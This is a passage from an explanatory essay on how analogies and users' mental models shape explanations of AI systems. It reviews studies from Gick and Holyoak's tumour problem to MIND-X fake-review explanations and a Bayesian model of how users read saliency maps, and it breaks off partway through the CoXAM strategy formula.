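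Spellman and Holyoak tested how purpose affects analogy with two soap operas. In one, a professor called Peter was the boss of his assistant, Mary, and was in love with her. In the other, the bosses and the people in love were different characters, so Peter could correspond to a boss or to someone in love. Students had to write the next episode of the second soap opera. Some based it on an episode in which Peter tried to steal the credit for Mary's ideas, and they tended to match him with a boss. Others based it on an episode in which he tried to seduce her, and tended to match him with someone in love. When the researchers later asked directly who corresponded to whom, the assignment still affected the students' answers, but less strongly.

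Holyoak and Thagard take this as evidence that purpose affects the matching itself. The structure-mapping engine assesses relevance only after matching. However, Gentner and Forbus accept that people may represent the same situation differently in different contexts, so the assignment could have changed what the students had in mind before they started to compare. The soap opera results don't seem to settle which explanation is right. On either account, two people may match up the same analogy differently because they have different knowledge or purposes.

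### Why useful analogies do not come to mind

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a medical problem. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would have no effect on either. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

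Before they saw the problem, some students read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined so that small groups could pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. He sent small groups down different roads, and they converged on the fortress at the same time. Other students read about a general who used the same roads in the same way, but for a parade to impress a dictator. The researchers told both groups of students that the story might give them hints. A control group read no story.

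| Story | Students | Suggested rays from several directions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the fortress | 47 | 76% |
| Parade | 45 | 49% |
| None | 50 | 8% |

These figures include students who gave only part of the solution. The two stories described the general's solution in almost the same words, but the attack story helped more because the general in it, like the doctor, needed great force and could not send it all by one route. The match was imperfect, since the mines would have destroyed the general's own army whereas the rays would have destroyed the tissue around the tumour, but most students coped with the difference.

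Reading the attack story also led students to propose fewer solutions besides the converging rays, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 in the control group. Only 2% of them thought of shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, while 28% of the control group did.

These results all came from students who had been given a hint. When Gick and Holyoak ran further experiments without one, far fewer students used the story. An open textbook chapter, *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, summarises this work and a 1983 follow-up, reporting that 10% of people solved the problem unaided, 30% after reading the story, and between 75% and 92% after a hint to use it. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Many people can evidently apply an analogy that they would not have noticed themselves.

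Which analogies people notice depends heavily on surface likeness. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that beginners in statistics or programming often use earlier examples as guides, but that people are much less likely to do this unprompted when the two cases come from different subjects and look unalike. Gentner had already suggested that a case involving similar objects is easy to recall, but has so much in common with the new one that it is hard to tell which likenesses matter. A distant case would be more instructive because it shares little except the important relations, but nothing on the surface brings it to mind.

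Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike anything people do in ordinary life. People produced many more analogies when asked to make a persuasive argument, but they might have been inventing those analogies instead of remembering them. Gentner's 2025 review describes how Trench and Minervino dealt with this problem. They gave people scenarios analogous to scenes from popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to argue by analogy. 70% used the film when the scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not.

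People sometimes recall a distant analogy, and experts do so more often in their own field. Having struggled with the problem first also helps. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a puzzle did better after seeing an analogous cue, even when nobody pointed out the connection. Someone writing an explanation still can't count on readers to recall an analogy, and has to supply it.

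### Electricity as water and as a crowd

People who talk about electric current "flowing" may be reasoning from what they know about water, or they may only be borrowing the word. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tried to find out which by comparing two popular analogies. In one, current is water, a battery is a reservoir or pump, and a resistor is a narrow section of pipe. In the other, current is a crowd moving along a corridor, and a resistor is a narrow gate. If people reason from these analogies, each one should make different problems easy.

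The problems used four circuits, each with an extra battery or resistor. By Ohm's law, current equals voltage divided by resistance, so the correct answers are as follows:

| Added to a circuit with one battery and one resistor | Current |
|---|---|
| A second battery in series (one after the other) | Doubles |
| A second battery in parallel (side by side) | Stays the same |
| A second resistor in series | Halves |
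| A second resistor in parallel | Doubles |

Beginners tend to assume that adding batteries increases the current and adding resistors reduces it. This is true in series circuits but not in parallel ones. Comparing electricity to flowing water should help with parallel batteries. Stacking one reservoir on another doubles the height of the water and so doubles the pressure, but two reservoirs side by side produce no more pressure than one. Comparing electricity to a moving crowd should help with parallel resistors, because twice as many people can get through two gates side by side. With water, people tend to see two narrow pipes as two obstacles. One person who was thinking about pipes predicted that a second resistor in parallel would reduce the current. When the experimenter suggested a crowd instead, the person quickly worked out that the current would increase.

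In Experiment 1, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics judged whether the current in each of the four circuits would be greater than, equal to or less than the current in the simple circuit. Afterwards they reported what they had been thinking of. The analysis included only students who had used the same analogy throughout. Those who had used water also had to have answered two questions about reservoirs correctly. That left 15 people, seven who had thought of water and eight who had thought of moving objects. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, while the moving-objects group did better on resistors.

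Gentner and Gentner reported this difference in pattern as significant at the 5% level, with F(1,13) = 4.53. But F has to reach 4.67 for a sample of this size, so the result is borderline. The participants also chose their own analogies and named them only after solving the problems. Someone who found the resistor problems easy for another reason might have decided afterward that they had been thinking of a crowd.

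Experiment 2 avoided this weakness by assigning each student an analogy. Eighteen students learned Ohm's law and read a one-page explanation of electricity. Seven read about a crowd of mice running through gates while a loudspeaker shouted encouragement, six about water driven by a pump, and five about water from a reservoir.

The analogy with a crowd of mice helped with parallel resistors. When the researchers asked how the current would compare with that in the simple circuit, 93% of the crowd group's answers were right, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. This scoring was lenient, since it accepted "equal" as well as the correct answer, "greater". On another task, where only "greater" counted, the crowd group scored 71%, the pump group 50% and the reservoir group 40%, but these differences were not significant. The crowd group also did significantly better than the water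 groups on a question about voltage, with 86% correct, compared with 42% for the pump group and 50% for the reservoir group.

The reservoir group was predicted to be best at seeing that a second battery in parallel leaves the voltage unchanged, but only 40% of its answers were right, compared with 64% in the crowd group and 33% in the pump group. When people marked the voltage on a scale, the crowd group did significantly better than both water groups, although its analogy had no obvious counterpart for two batteries.

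Gentner and Gentner had also tested what people knew about water, and the problem turned out to be that they understood it poorly. The reservoir group got only 35% of the questions about flow between reservoirs right. Later interviews confirmed that even college-educated people often misunderstand how water flows. Many think the flow is strong when it leaves the reservoir and gets weaker along the pipe, when the same amount actually passes every point. People make the same mistake about electric current.

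The researchers concluded that the students had reasoned by analogy after all, but from false beliefs about the base. This would explain the failure, but people may instead have a vague idea of "strength" that fades with distance and apply it to water and electricity separately, without comparing the two. The researchers also suspected that one page of reading was too little to make everyone adopt a new analogy. Experiment 2 had five to seven people per group, so it gives limited support to the claim that analogies change how people reason, but it is a clear warning against assuming that people understand the base.

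### What a good explanatory analogy needs

The invented loan classifier from earlier approves an application if income minus half the debt is at least 30. A lender could compare it with an exam that gives one mark for every right answer, takes off half a mark for every wrong one, and has a pass mark of 30. The refused applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 30, is like a candidate with 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones, who scores 25 and fails.

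This comparison doesn't help someone who has never come across an exam that takes marks off for wrong answers. Familiarity with other exams is not enough, just as a lifetime of using taps did not teach Gentner and Gentner's students how reservoirs combine. The reader has to know the relations in the base that the explanation depends on. A lender could check this by asking a few applicants what happens to a candidate's mark after two more wrong answers and one more right one. Applicants who know that the mark stays the same know enough to follow the analogy.

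The lender should also say that income corresponds to right answers, debt to wrong answers, and approval to a pass. If it only says that the decision is "like an exam", applicants may mistake the questions on the application form for the exam questions and worry about filling it in correctly. The students who compared the Gulf War with the Second World War mapped the same analogy in two different ways, and most people who read about the fortress needed a hint before they used it.

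The exam is a useful base for the analogy because a connected system carries over. Right answers make up for wrong ones at a fixed rate, and the balance determines the result. This shows an applicant that there is no fixed limit on debt, since a candidate with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones passes with 40 marks. The lender could instead compare the classifier with a strict bank manager, who is much more like it on the surface because both deal with loans and turn people down. But the applicant could not work out from this comparison how much debt to pay off. The *Star Trek* story in Kieras's experiment was no help for the same reason.

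Finally, the lender has to say where the analogy fails, because applicants can't tell which of their candidate inferences are false. In an exam with a fixed number of questions, a student who answers every question can get more right only by getting fewer wrong, whereas income and debt can both rise at once. Wrong answers are also mistakes, so an applicant might conclude that the lender regards any debt as a failing. A sentence on each point would prevent these misunderstandings, or at least give the applicant a reason to doubt them.

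For a more complicated system, one base may not be enough. Collins and Gentner, in *How people construct mental models*, describe how people explain evaporation by combining several partial analogies. Some picture a molecule leaving the water as a rocket that has to go fast enough to escape the earth's gravity. The need for speed carries over correctly, but the attraction of other molecules holds the molecule back more than gravity does. People may then use a different analogy for the air, such as a container that fills up. Some connect these analogies into a consistent whole, while others end up with analogies that contradict one another. An explanation that uses two bases therefore has to make clear which part of the system each one explains.

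Asking people whether they like an analogy will not reveal these faults. In *Analogy Use in Parental Explanation*, Gao, Que and colleagues (2022) collected 257 answers that Chinese parents gave to children's questions. They found that 14% of the answers contained an analogy, such as one comparing eating with putting fuel in a car. Another 201 adults rated a selection of the answers. They found those with analogies more satisfying, even allowing for their greater length, and preferred the analogies that trained researchers considered good. But they did not have to use what they had read to work out anything new.

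## Designing explanations from what users already believe

People usually have some idea of how a system works before anyone explains it to them. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a guide for designers of AI products, gives the example of people who have always labelled their email by hand. They may assume that a program also reads each message and considers its meaning and importance, when it may instead use the message's length or the time of day it was sent. A designer who knows about this belief can correct it. Otherwise, the designer might write "This resembles other messages you marked as important", and users would think the messages were similar in meaning.

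### Finding the beliefs that matter

Malin Eiband and colleagues developed a procedure for working with such beliefs in 2018, during six months spent making an app easier to understand. *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* separates what to explain from how to present it. To decide what to explain, designers first write down an expert mental model, the picture of the algorithm that an ideally informed user would have. They then find out what users believe and record where the two agree and differ. They use this comparison to build the model they want users to end up with. According to *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022), this target model contains only what users and experts consider relevant and useful, and Eiband's team worked it out in a study with 15 participants.

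There are many ways to find out what users believe. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, in their proposal for a 2027 workshop, list several that a lender could use with loan applicants:

| Method | What the lender might ask |
|---|---|
| Interview | "How do you think we decide who gets a loan?" |
| Thinking aloud | "Fill in this application and tell us what is going through your mind." |
| Teach-back | "Explain our decisions to someone who has never applied." |
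| Prediction test | "Would we lend to someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 40?" |
| Drawing | "Draw what happens to your application after you send it." |
| Card sorting | "Sort these applicants into groups that we would treat alike." |

Mueller and colleagues also describe mixtures of these, such as questioning people about their thoughts while they search the web.

Interviews and prediction tests can give different impressions of the same person. The woman in Kempton's study, for example, would have passed an interview about her thermostat but might have failed a prediction test. A wrong prediction also does not show which belief led to it.

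*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that researchers' methods depended more on the type of AI system and the habits of their field than on any theory of mental models. This makes it hard to compare results from different studies.

Some false beliefs are not worth correcting. A loan applicant who thinks Monday is a lucky day to apply loses at most a few days, but one who wrongly believes in a debt ceiling may never apply for a loan the lender would have approved. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues mention a more serious mistake. Programmers keep a list of files that their version-control software should ignore, and some may believe an AI coding agent cannot read those files. If they are wrong, they may send confidential data to another company without knowing it.

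After explaining the system, the designer tests users again, preferably on cases where the system behaves differently from what their old belief would lead them to expect. One round may not be enough. In an earlier field study by Tullio and colleagues, users of a system that predicted whether office workers were available often found ways to fit contrary evidence into their existing mental models.

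### A music recommender with four explanations

Designers also have to decide how far to simplify and how much to leave out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) treats these as separate choices. Soundness is how truthfully an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system it covers. "We refuse any debt above 20" is an unsound explanation of the loan classifier, while "A higher debt lowers your score" is sound but incomplete.

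The researchers built a program that recommended songs in two stages. Each participant named five artists, and the program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 people with the most similar taste. It picked 20 other artists whom those people often played. It then chose songs by these artists using 100 decision trees, each a series of questions about features such as tempo, loudness and energy. The program recommended the songs that the most trees predicted the participant would like.

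Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and had explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the program had chosen it. The medium group had five people, and the other three groups had four each.

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of the song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence shown | Diagram of the whole process |
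|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One simpler tree that approximated them | 10 | Yes | No |
| High | Low | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low | High | A single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone also received a sheet listing all the features the program could use. The researchers scored each person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a 0-to-10 scale.

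People given the fullest explanations got three of the top four scores, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to work best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. Nobody understood the program perfectly, and the highest score was 8.4.

Completeness seems to have mattered most. People in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the program used, compared with 4.3 in the other groups, and 4.6 that it didn't use, compared with 6.3. They were also better at explaining how it picked artists. Almost no one was interested in the program's stated confidence in each song, but half of the people who correctly described how it chose artists had referred to the diagram of the whole process.

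Greater soundness alone had no such benefit, and people understood the choice of artists less well as soundness increased. The sheets of decision trees may have taken up their attention. People who had the sheets looked at them repeatedly, and expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. The group with high soundness and low completeness had some of the worst mental models.

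Low soundness caused a different problem. The group whose sheets reduced each choice to a single feature included the three people who trusted the explanations least. One of them could not understand why loudness kept appearing on the sheets. That person was right to be suspicious, since the program used many features, but the group also wrongly concluded that the explanations left a lot out.

All 17 people assumed at some point that the program had information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. This may be the most useful result for a designer. One woman had read the list of features several times before she asked whether the computer took the lyrics into account. She read it again and decided that it probably didn't. A complete list of what a program uses evidently does not stop people from assuming that it uses other things. A sentence such as "The program does not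 use the lyrics" might prevent this, but a designer would have to talk to users to know that they needed it.

Four or five people per group are too few to establish any of these differences firmly. The scoring also put the medium group at a disadvantage. Their sheets showed one decision tree, but the scoring treated the belief that the program followed a single path through one tree as an error, so participants could lose marks for believing the explanation. Misleading them in this way is a fair criticism of the explanation, but it makes the group's low scores less surprising.

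Kulesza and colleagues suggested giving people a concrete explanation first and letting them open more general ones. A 2026 study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, supports giving details in stages. People who received a detailed account of an AI system's training data in stages took in more than those who received a summary, and found it no more taxing. Giving people all the details at once did not consistently help them criticise the system better than a summary did. Users felt most comfortable with the summaries, but the summaries were not necessarily adequate.

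### Explaining fake reviews in shoppers' terms

Kulesza and colleagues judged people's beliefs by how well they matched the program. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, October 2026) presents MIND-X, a method that puts more weight on whether an explanation makes sense to its users, and demonstrates it on fake product reviews. Programs that detect fake reviews often highlight the words that counted most towards the verdict. But genuine and fake reviews use much the same words, so the highlights mean little to shoppers.

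MIND-X has six steps:

1. Choose the AI system that will make the decisions. The researchers used ChatGPT 5.0 instead of training a classifier of their own.
2. Find out how users think about the task. Ten people, all with university degrees, judged genuine and fake reviews in video interviews while thinking aloud. They trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. Long descriptions, contradictions, repeated urging to buy and studio-quality photographs made them suspicious.
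3. Turn these beliefs into instructions for the AI system. A prompt told ChatGPT to classify a review as real or fake, then to name at least two or three cues, with the impression each would make on a person and the reason it affected the verdict.
4. Decide what the explanations should achieve. The researchers chose understandability, satisfaction, trust, help with decisions, persuasiveness and low mental effort.
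5. Adapt the explanations to their readers. A second prompt gave ChatGPT its own earlier answer, without the review, and asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language".
6. Test the explanations on people.

In one review in the test, the reviewer praised a brand of toys and claimed to have bought the product for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday. ChatGPT explained its verdict by calling this a contradiction that made the story unbelievable. People in the interviews had said contradictions made them suspicious, so shoppers would probably accept this reason. The review was indeed fake, but a parent with two children could easily buy the same toy twice.

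In the final step, 166 online shoppers saw six reviews, each with a written explanation and a version with highlighted words, and compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (writing much better). The written explanations won on every measure:

| Measure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with decisions | 1.20 |
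| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Low mental effort | 0.83 |

A few people liked the highlighting because it was quick, and several wanted a combination of the two.

The reason for this clear preference is uncertain because one explanation consisted of sentences and the other of coloured words, and they came from different classifiers. To find out whether the interviews made any difference, the researchers would have to compare these explanations with ones that ChatGPT wrote without the shoppers' cues. The measures were also hard to tell apart. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, which suggests that people gave one overall judgement instead of rating each measure separately. Naveed and colleagues accept that this makes the order of the measures uncertain.

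The rating for help with decisions reflects people's impressions, since nobody measured whether they became better at spotting fake reviews. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study couldn't test whether the explanations helped people notice errors or led people to accept them.

### What data scientists want to know

In *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) gave users a chance to correct the researchers' first attempt. They worked at Siemens on explanations for data scientists, who train and maintain machine learning models. The explanations were for a planned AI system that would build, deploy and repair such models with little human help.

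The researchers produced diagrams of the information that people in a particular job need for a particular task. They call each diagram a mental model for explanations, although it is closer to a specification than to a description of what anyone believes. A specialist in human-centred AI and a data scientist drafted the diagrams, and a second data scientist helped check them. For each task, they asked what information a user would need in order to understand how and why the system reached a result, whether the result was valid, and how well the system would work in future. Twelve Siemens employees with 3 to 36 years of experience then commented on the diagrams in interviews of one to two hours. The team revised the diagrams, made a mock-up of the screens, and went back to the same twelve people.

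The first diagrams consisted largely of performance figures, data sets and rankings, but participants wanted to know much more about the setting in which a model would work. The revised version includes, for example, a factory's lighting, dust and conveyor-belt speed, which can affect a model that inspects circuit boards. When a model started to fail, participants wanted to see patterns, such as a score that drops on one machine every Monday between 6 and 9 a.m. They also asked what it would cost to do nothing.

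In the second round, 11 of the 12 agreed or strongly agreed that the information would help a data scientist choose a model with confidence, and 11 said the same about choosing a repair. On average, they ranked understanding the reason for a result as the most important purpose of an explanation, although one said, "I don't care why it works if it works."

Degen and colleagues concluded that explanations for data scientists should be causal stories that move from the context and symptom to the cause and then the remedy. The participants' choices only weakly support this. For each of five purposes, they selected the parts of the repair diagram that would help. The ranked list of possible repairs received 41 of a possible 60 selections, but the causal chain received only 7. Participants may have seen the chain as a good way to arrange the other information but not found it informative in itself.

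The twelve were also judging diagrams that the team had already changed to suit them, and Degen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced their opinions. Nobody used the explanations to make an actual decision.

### When users' beliefs are false

If a lender learns from interviews that applicants believe in a fixed debt limit, it could tell them, "Your debt is above our limit." They will accept this easily because it fits what they already think, but it is false. The lender could instead correct the belief by saying, "We have no fixed limit on debt, but every 2 thousand of debt cancels out 1 thousand of income."

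Eiband's procedure offers some protection because designers compare users' beliefs with an expert's account before they write anything. They may still choose to leave an error uncorrected, but they know about it. Kulesza and colleagues varied how far explanations were from the truth and found that people may notice when the distance is large. Degen and colleagues had no existing system that an explanation could misdescribe, and designers could use their results to build one that supplies the information users want. They warn that a causal story only asserts that one thing caused the next, and that data scientists have to check each link. Their participants had asked for the means to check, including the raw data and the simulated cases behind a recommendation.

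The danger is greatest with MIND-X, which takes the content of its explanations from users' beliefs. The prompt tells ChatGPT to base its verdict on the shoppers' cues, which might make the system work more as they expect. But the researchers did not test whether the cues ChatGPT named had affected its verdicts. The prompt also lists imagery among the cues, although the only input is the review's text. A simple check would have been to delete one of the two presents from the toy review and see whether the verdict changed.

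The shoppers' beliefs were also unreliable. One interviewee had thought that fake reviews were long and polished, but learned from the correct answers that they often weren't. An explanation that cites length and polish would reinforce that belief in other shoppers.

Naveed and colleagues argue that an explanation's faithfulness to the AI system is neither necessary nor sufficient to help people make sense of a decision. Their experiment supports the claim that faithfulness is not sufficient, since many participants could not make sense of the highlighted words. The claim that it is not necessary is harder to accept if people use explanations to decide when to rely on a system. Shoppers who read that ChatGPT caught a contradiction will expect it to catch others. The researchers recognise the danger of persuasive stories that have little to do with the system's reasoning. They propose "double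 accountability", under which an explanation must fit both the system's decision procedure and the evidence in the review, and researchers test it for both. They left testing the fit with the system's decision procedure to future work.

In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) hold that understanding something involves changing earlier beliefs as well as adding information. They recommend that a system try to identify the user's current beliefs so that it can work out how to change them. Some researchers build mathematical models of the user for this purpose.

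### Who decides what users should understand

All these methods leave the final decisions to the designers. Christian Schulz objects to this in *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, and traces the problem to Norman. In Schulz's reading, developers construct both Norman's conceptual model and the user's mental model, because they work from their own picture of what users think. The criticism fits the studies above fairly well. Researchers sorted the shoppers' remarks into themes and wrote the prompt, and the Siemens team decided which of its colleagues' suggestions to adopt.

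Schulz writes from a research centre at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld that studies how people and AI systems construct explanations together. He draws on Taina Bucher's idea of the algorithmic imaginary, which covers people's ideas about what algorithms are, how they work and what they should be. People on social media act on their theories of the algorithm, which then adjusts to their behaviour, so their beliefs can help shape the system. Schulz wants an account of mental models that includes users, developers and the AI system without ranking one above the others. He presents this as a starting point for research and offers no procedure for designers.

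Giving every view equal standing would not help the refused applicant. The classifier subtracts half the debt whatever anyone believes, and an applicant who still believes there is a ceiling will make worse plans. Schulz's criticism is stronger on the question of what needs explaining. An applicant might want to know why the lender treats a student loan like a gambling debt. The one-line rule does not explain this, and a list of users' errors would not include it, because the applicant has made no error.

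Mueller, Veinott and colleagues offer a more practical version of joint construction. They see explaining as two sides reaching common ground, so a statement or picture doesn't count as an explanation until somebody has understood it. People tend to want explanations when something surprises them, and may need new ones when the system changes. In a conversation, the applicant might ask, "What is your limit on debt?" The question reveals the false belief, and the lender can reply that there is no limit and show what the applicant's own income allows. The lender thus learns what each applicant thinks when it matters, whereas MIND-X relies on interviews with ten graduates. An AI system holding this conversation for the lender would need access to the rule, or it might make up a limit.

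## Predicting what a user will conclude from an explanation

A lender can learn from interviews that applicants believe in a debt ceiling, but not what they will conclude from a particular sentence or picture. Researchers usually find this out by testing each explanation on people, which is slow and must be repeated for each new system. Some therefore write their theory of the user as a formula or program that takes an explanation and calculates how likely the user is to draw each conclusion. They can then use experiments to find exactly where the theory is wrong.

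In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) use established ideas in psychology to predict what users will conclude from an explanation. They object to the shortcut of training a machine learning model on people's past answers because it uses one black box to explain another. Such a model might fail on a new kind of explanation, and it would not show the designer why users go wrong.

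### Users expect the AI to agree with them

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) use the term "belief projection" for the way people who know little about an AI system assume that it will judge as they do. For example, people who can easily tell a barn from a flagpole don't expect a computer to confuse the two. The researchers tested this idea with ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2016. Participants looked at a photograph and two labels, and predicted which label the classifier had chosen. The classifier had mislabeled two-thirds of the photographs.

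The 76 people who had no explanation predicted 85% of the classifier's correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes. Another 66 people also saw example photographs and saliency maps, which are images marked to show which regions mattered to the output. They predicted 79% of the correct answers and 44% of the mistakes. The explanations made people more willing to believe that the classifier was wrong, including in some cases where it was right.

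People can often predict a system well by projecting their own judgment onto it. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. People predicted best when the algorithm ranked posts by a single concept that came readily to mind and applied it as they would, even if the algorithm used a large language model. When any of these conditions was missing, people did little better than guessing, even if the algorithm only counted certain words. People can evidently predict a system they don't understand if its judgments match their own, so they need an explanation most when its judgments differ.

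### From a saliency map to a conclusion

According to the 2022 theory, people interpret an AI's explanation by comparing it with the explanations they would give themselves for each possible output. Suppose a photograph shows a barn with a flagpole beside it. A user would justify the label "barn" by pointing to the walls and roof, and "flagpole" by pointing to the pole. If the saliency map highlights the pole, the user will suspect that the AI chose "flagpole".

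Yang and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ [p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)]

- x is the image, e is the explanation shown, and c is a label that the AI may have chosen.
- P(c | x) is the prior, the probability that the user gives to label c before seeing the explanation.
- p(e | c, x) is the likelihood, which measures how well the explanation fits label c in the user's eyes.
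- Σ adds up the products for all the possible labels, each called c′ in turn, so that the final probabilities total 1.
- P(c | e, x) is the posterior, the probability that the user gives to label c after seeing the explanation.

The likelihood comes from a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. It holds that the tendency to treat two things alike declines with the distance between them in a mental space, where similar things lie close together. For example, a bird that has eaten one earthworm is more likely to treat another as food the more similar it is to the first. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, describe the decline as close to exponential, so each equal step in distance reduces the tendency by about the same proportion. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) found support for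 this in 605,019 human judgements of natural images.

Applied to explanations, the law becomes:

p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − s))

Here s is the similarity between the map shown and the map the user would draw for label c, and exp is the exponential function. The positive number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the two maps become less similar. Researchers fit it to people's answers. The similarity is:

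s = Σ eᵢmᵢ ÷ (√Σeᵢ² × √Σmᵢ²)

where eᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the map shown, mᵢ is its brightness in the user's own map, and Σ adds up all the pixels. Two maps with no bright regions in common have a similarity of 0, and identical maps have a similarity of 1.

To see how this works, imagine a photograph with only two pixels, one on the barn and one on the pole. The saliency map gives the barn 0.6 and the pole 0.8. The user would mark only the barn for "barn" (1 and 0) and only the pole for "flagpole" (0 and 1), so the similarities are 0.6 and 0.8. If the user was 80% sure of "barn" beforehand and λ is 10, the calculation is as follows:

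| | Barn | Flagpole |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Similarity | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood | 10 × exp(−4) = 0.183 | 10 × exp(−2) = 1.353 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.147 | 0.271 |
| Posterior | 35% | 65% |

The map has changed the user's mind. With a λ of 5, the same map would have raised "flagpole" only to 40%, and the user would still have favoured "barn".

The calculation does not use the AI's actual choice. If the classifier had correctly chosen "barn" while relying mostly on the pole, an accurate saliency map would have led the user to the wrong answer. The theory therefore predicts when an explanation will mislead people as well as when it will help.

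### Testing the theory on 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues again used ResNet-50 in their experiment, with 30 photographs it had classified correctly and 59 it had classified incorrectly. Participants predicted whether the classifier had chosen the true label or one other. A group of 41 did this without an explanation, and their answers supplied the priors. Another 46 did it with saliency maps. To find out what maps people would draw themselves, the researchers asked 65 others to outline the object named by the true label, and 72 to outline the regions they thought the classifier had looked at if it chose the other label. The theory used the average drawing for each label.

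People without an explanation expected the classifier to be right 73% of the time, when it was right on only 34% of these photographs. Saliency maps changed their accuracy about as much as the theory predicted:

| | No explanation | With saliency maps | Theory's prediction with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |
| Classifier right | 86% | 83% | 84% |

The maps varied a good deal in quality, and 33 of the 89 made people's predictions worse. The theory still did well on individual photographs, with a correlation of .86 between predicted and actual accuracy. A perfect ranking of the photographs would give a correlation of 1.

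This figure makes the theory look better than it is. With or without a map, people did well on most photographs that the classifier got right and badly on most of the others, so a theory based only on their priors would also have ranked many of the photographs correctly. The researchers also had not planned this analysis before collecting the data, although they had planned the others.

A better test is what happens when the psychological assumptions change. Yang and colleagues altered the theory in three ways. Each time, they fitted λ (where there was one) to 88 photographs, predicted people's answers to the remaining one, and repeated this until they had left out every photograph once. All three alterations made the predictions significantly worse:

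| Alteration | Increase in average squared error |
|---|---|
| Users ignore the map and keep their prior | 0.014 |
| Users judge similarity by adding up the differences between pixels | 0.005 |
| Users do not find a map steadily more convincing as it gets closer to their own | 0.015 |

The first result shows that people took the maps into account. The third alteration, which treated very similar and very dissimilar maps alike, predicted people's answers about as badly as ignoring the maps altogether. So people seem to compare an explanation with what they would have pointed to themselves.

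The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. Yang and colleagues regard their measure of similarity as more natural for people than adding up differences between pixels, but both measures compare the maps pixel by pixel, whereas Shepard worked out distances in mental space from people's responses. The test of the exponential curve was also easy to pass, because hardly anyone would expect the alternative curve to fit. According to *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, Shepard's original law covered only the step from one familiar thing to one new thing, not the richer comparisons that people often make.

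### Seven ways to use rules and weights

People can take in a saliency map at a glance, but other explanations take work, which people do in different ways. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two common formats. A weights explanation gives each input a number to multiply it by, and the user adds up the results. The loan classifier's own formula is an example, with a weight of 1 for income and −½ for debt. A rules explanation is a decision tree. A rough tree for the same classifier might be: "Is your income at least 45? If so, we approve. If not, is your debt at most 20? If so, we approve. Otherwise, we refuse."

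The researchers asked 24 students to think aloud while they used both formats to predict an AI's output and then to change it by altering one input. They identified seven strategies, which the table applies to the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30:

| Task | Format | Strategy | What the applicant might think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Weights | Rough calculation | "40 minus half of 30 is about 25, so no." |
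| | Weights | General impression | "My debt looks high for my income, so probably no." |
| | Rules | Following the tree | "Income under 45, debt over 20, so no." |
| Change the output | Weights | Calculating backwards | "I'm 5 short, so I need 5 more income." |
| | Weights | Adjusting by impression | "Income matters most, so I'll raise it until it feels like enough." |
| | Rules | Crossing a threshold | "I'll bring my debt down to 20." |
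| | Either | Repeating an earlier change | "More income worked last time." |

Students could also use most of these strategies from memory, though those who followed a tree sometimes recalled the wrong threshold. Nobody managed to calculate backwards without seeing the weights. Students who relied on a general impression only had to remember roughly how much each input mattered and in which direction.

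### How CoXAM chooses a strategy

CoXAM, the program that the researchers built from these observations, simulates a person who can use any of the seven strategies. Its memory follows ACT-R, a long-standing computational theory of the mind, in which people recall a fact more easily if they have used it often or recently. CoXAM allows one second for reading each item and two for each piece of mental arithmetic. It then values a strategy by weighing its accuracy against its time:

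V = U − γ × T

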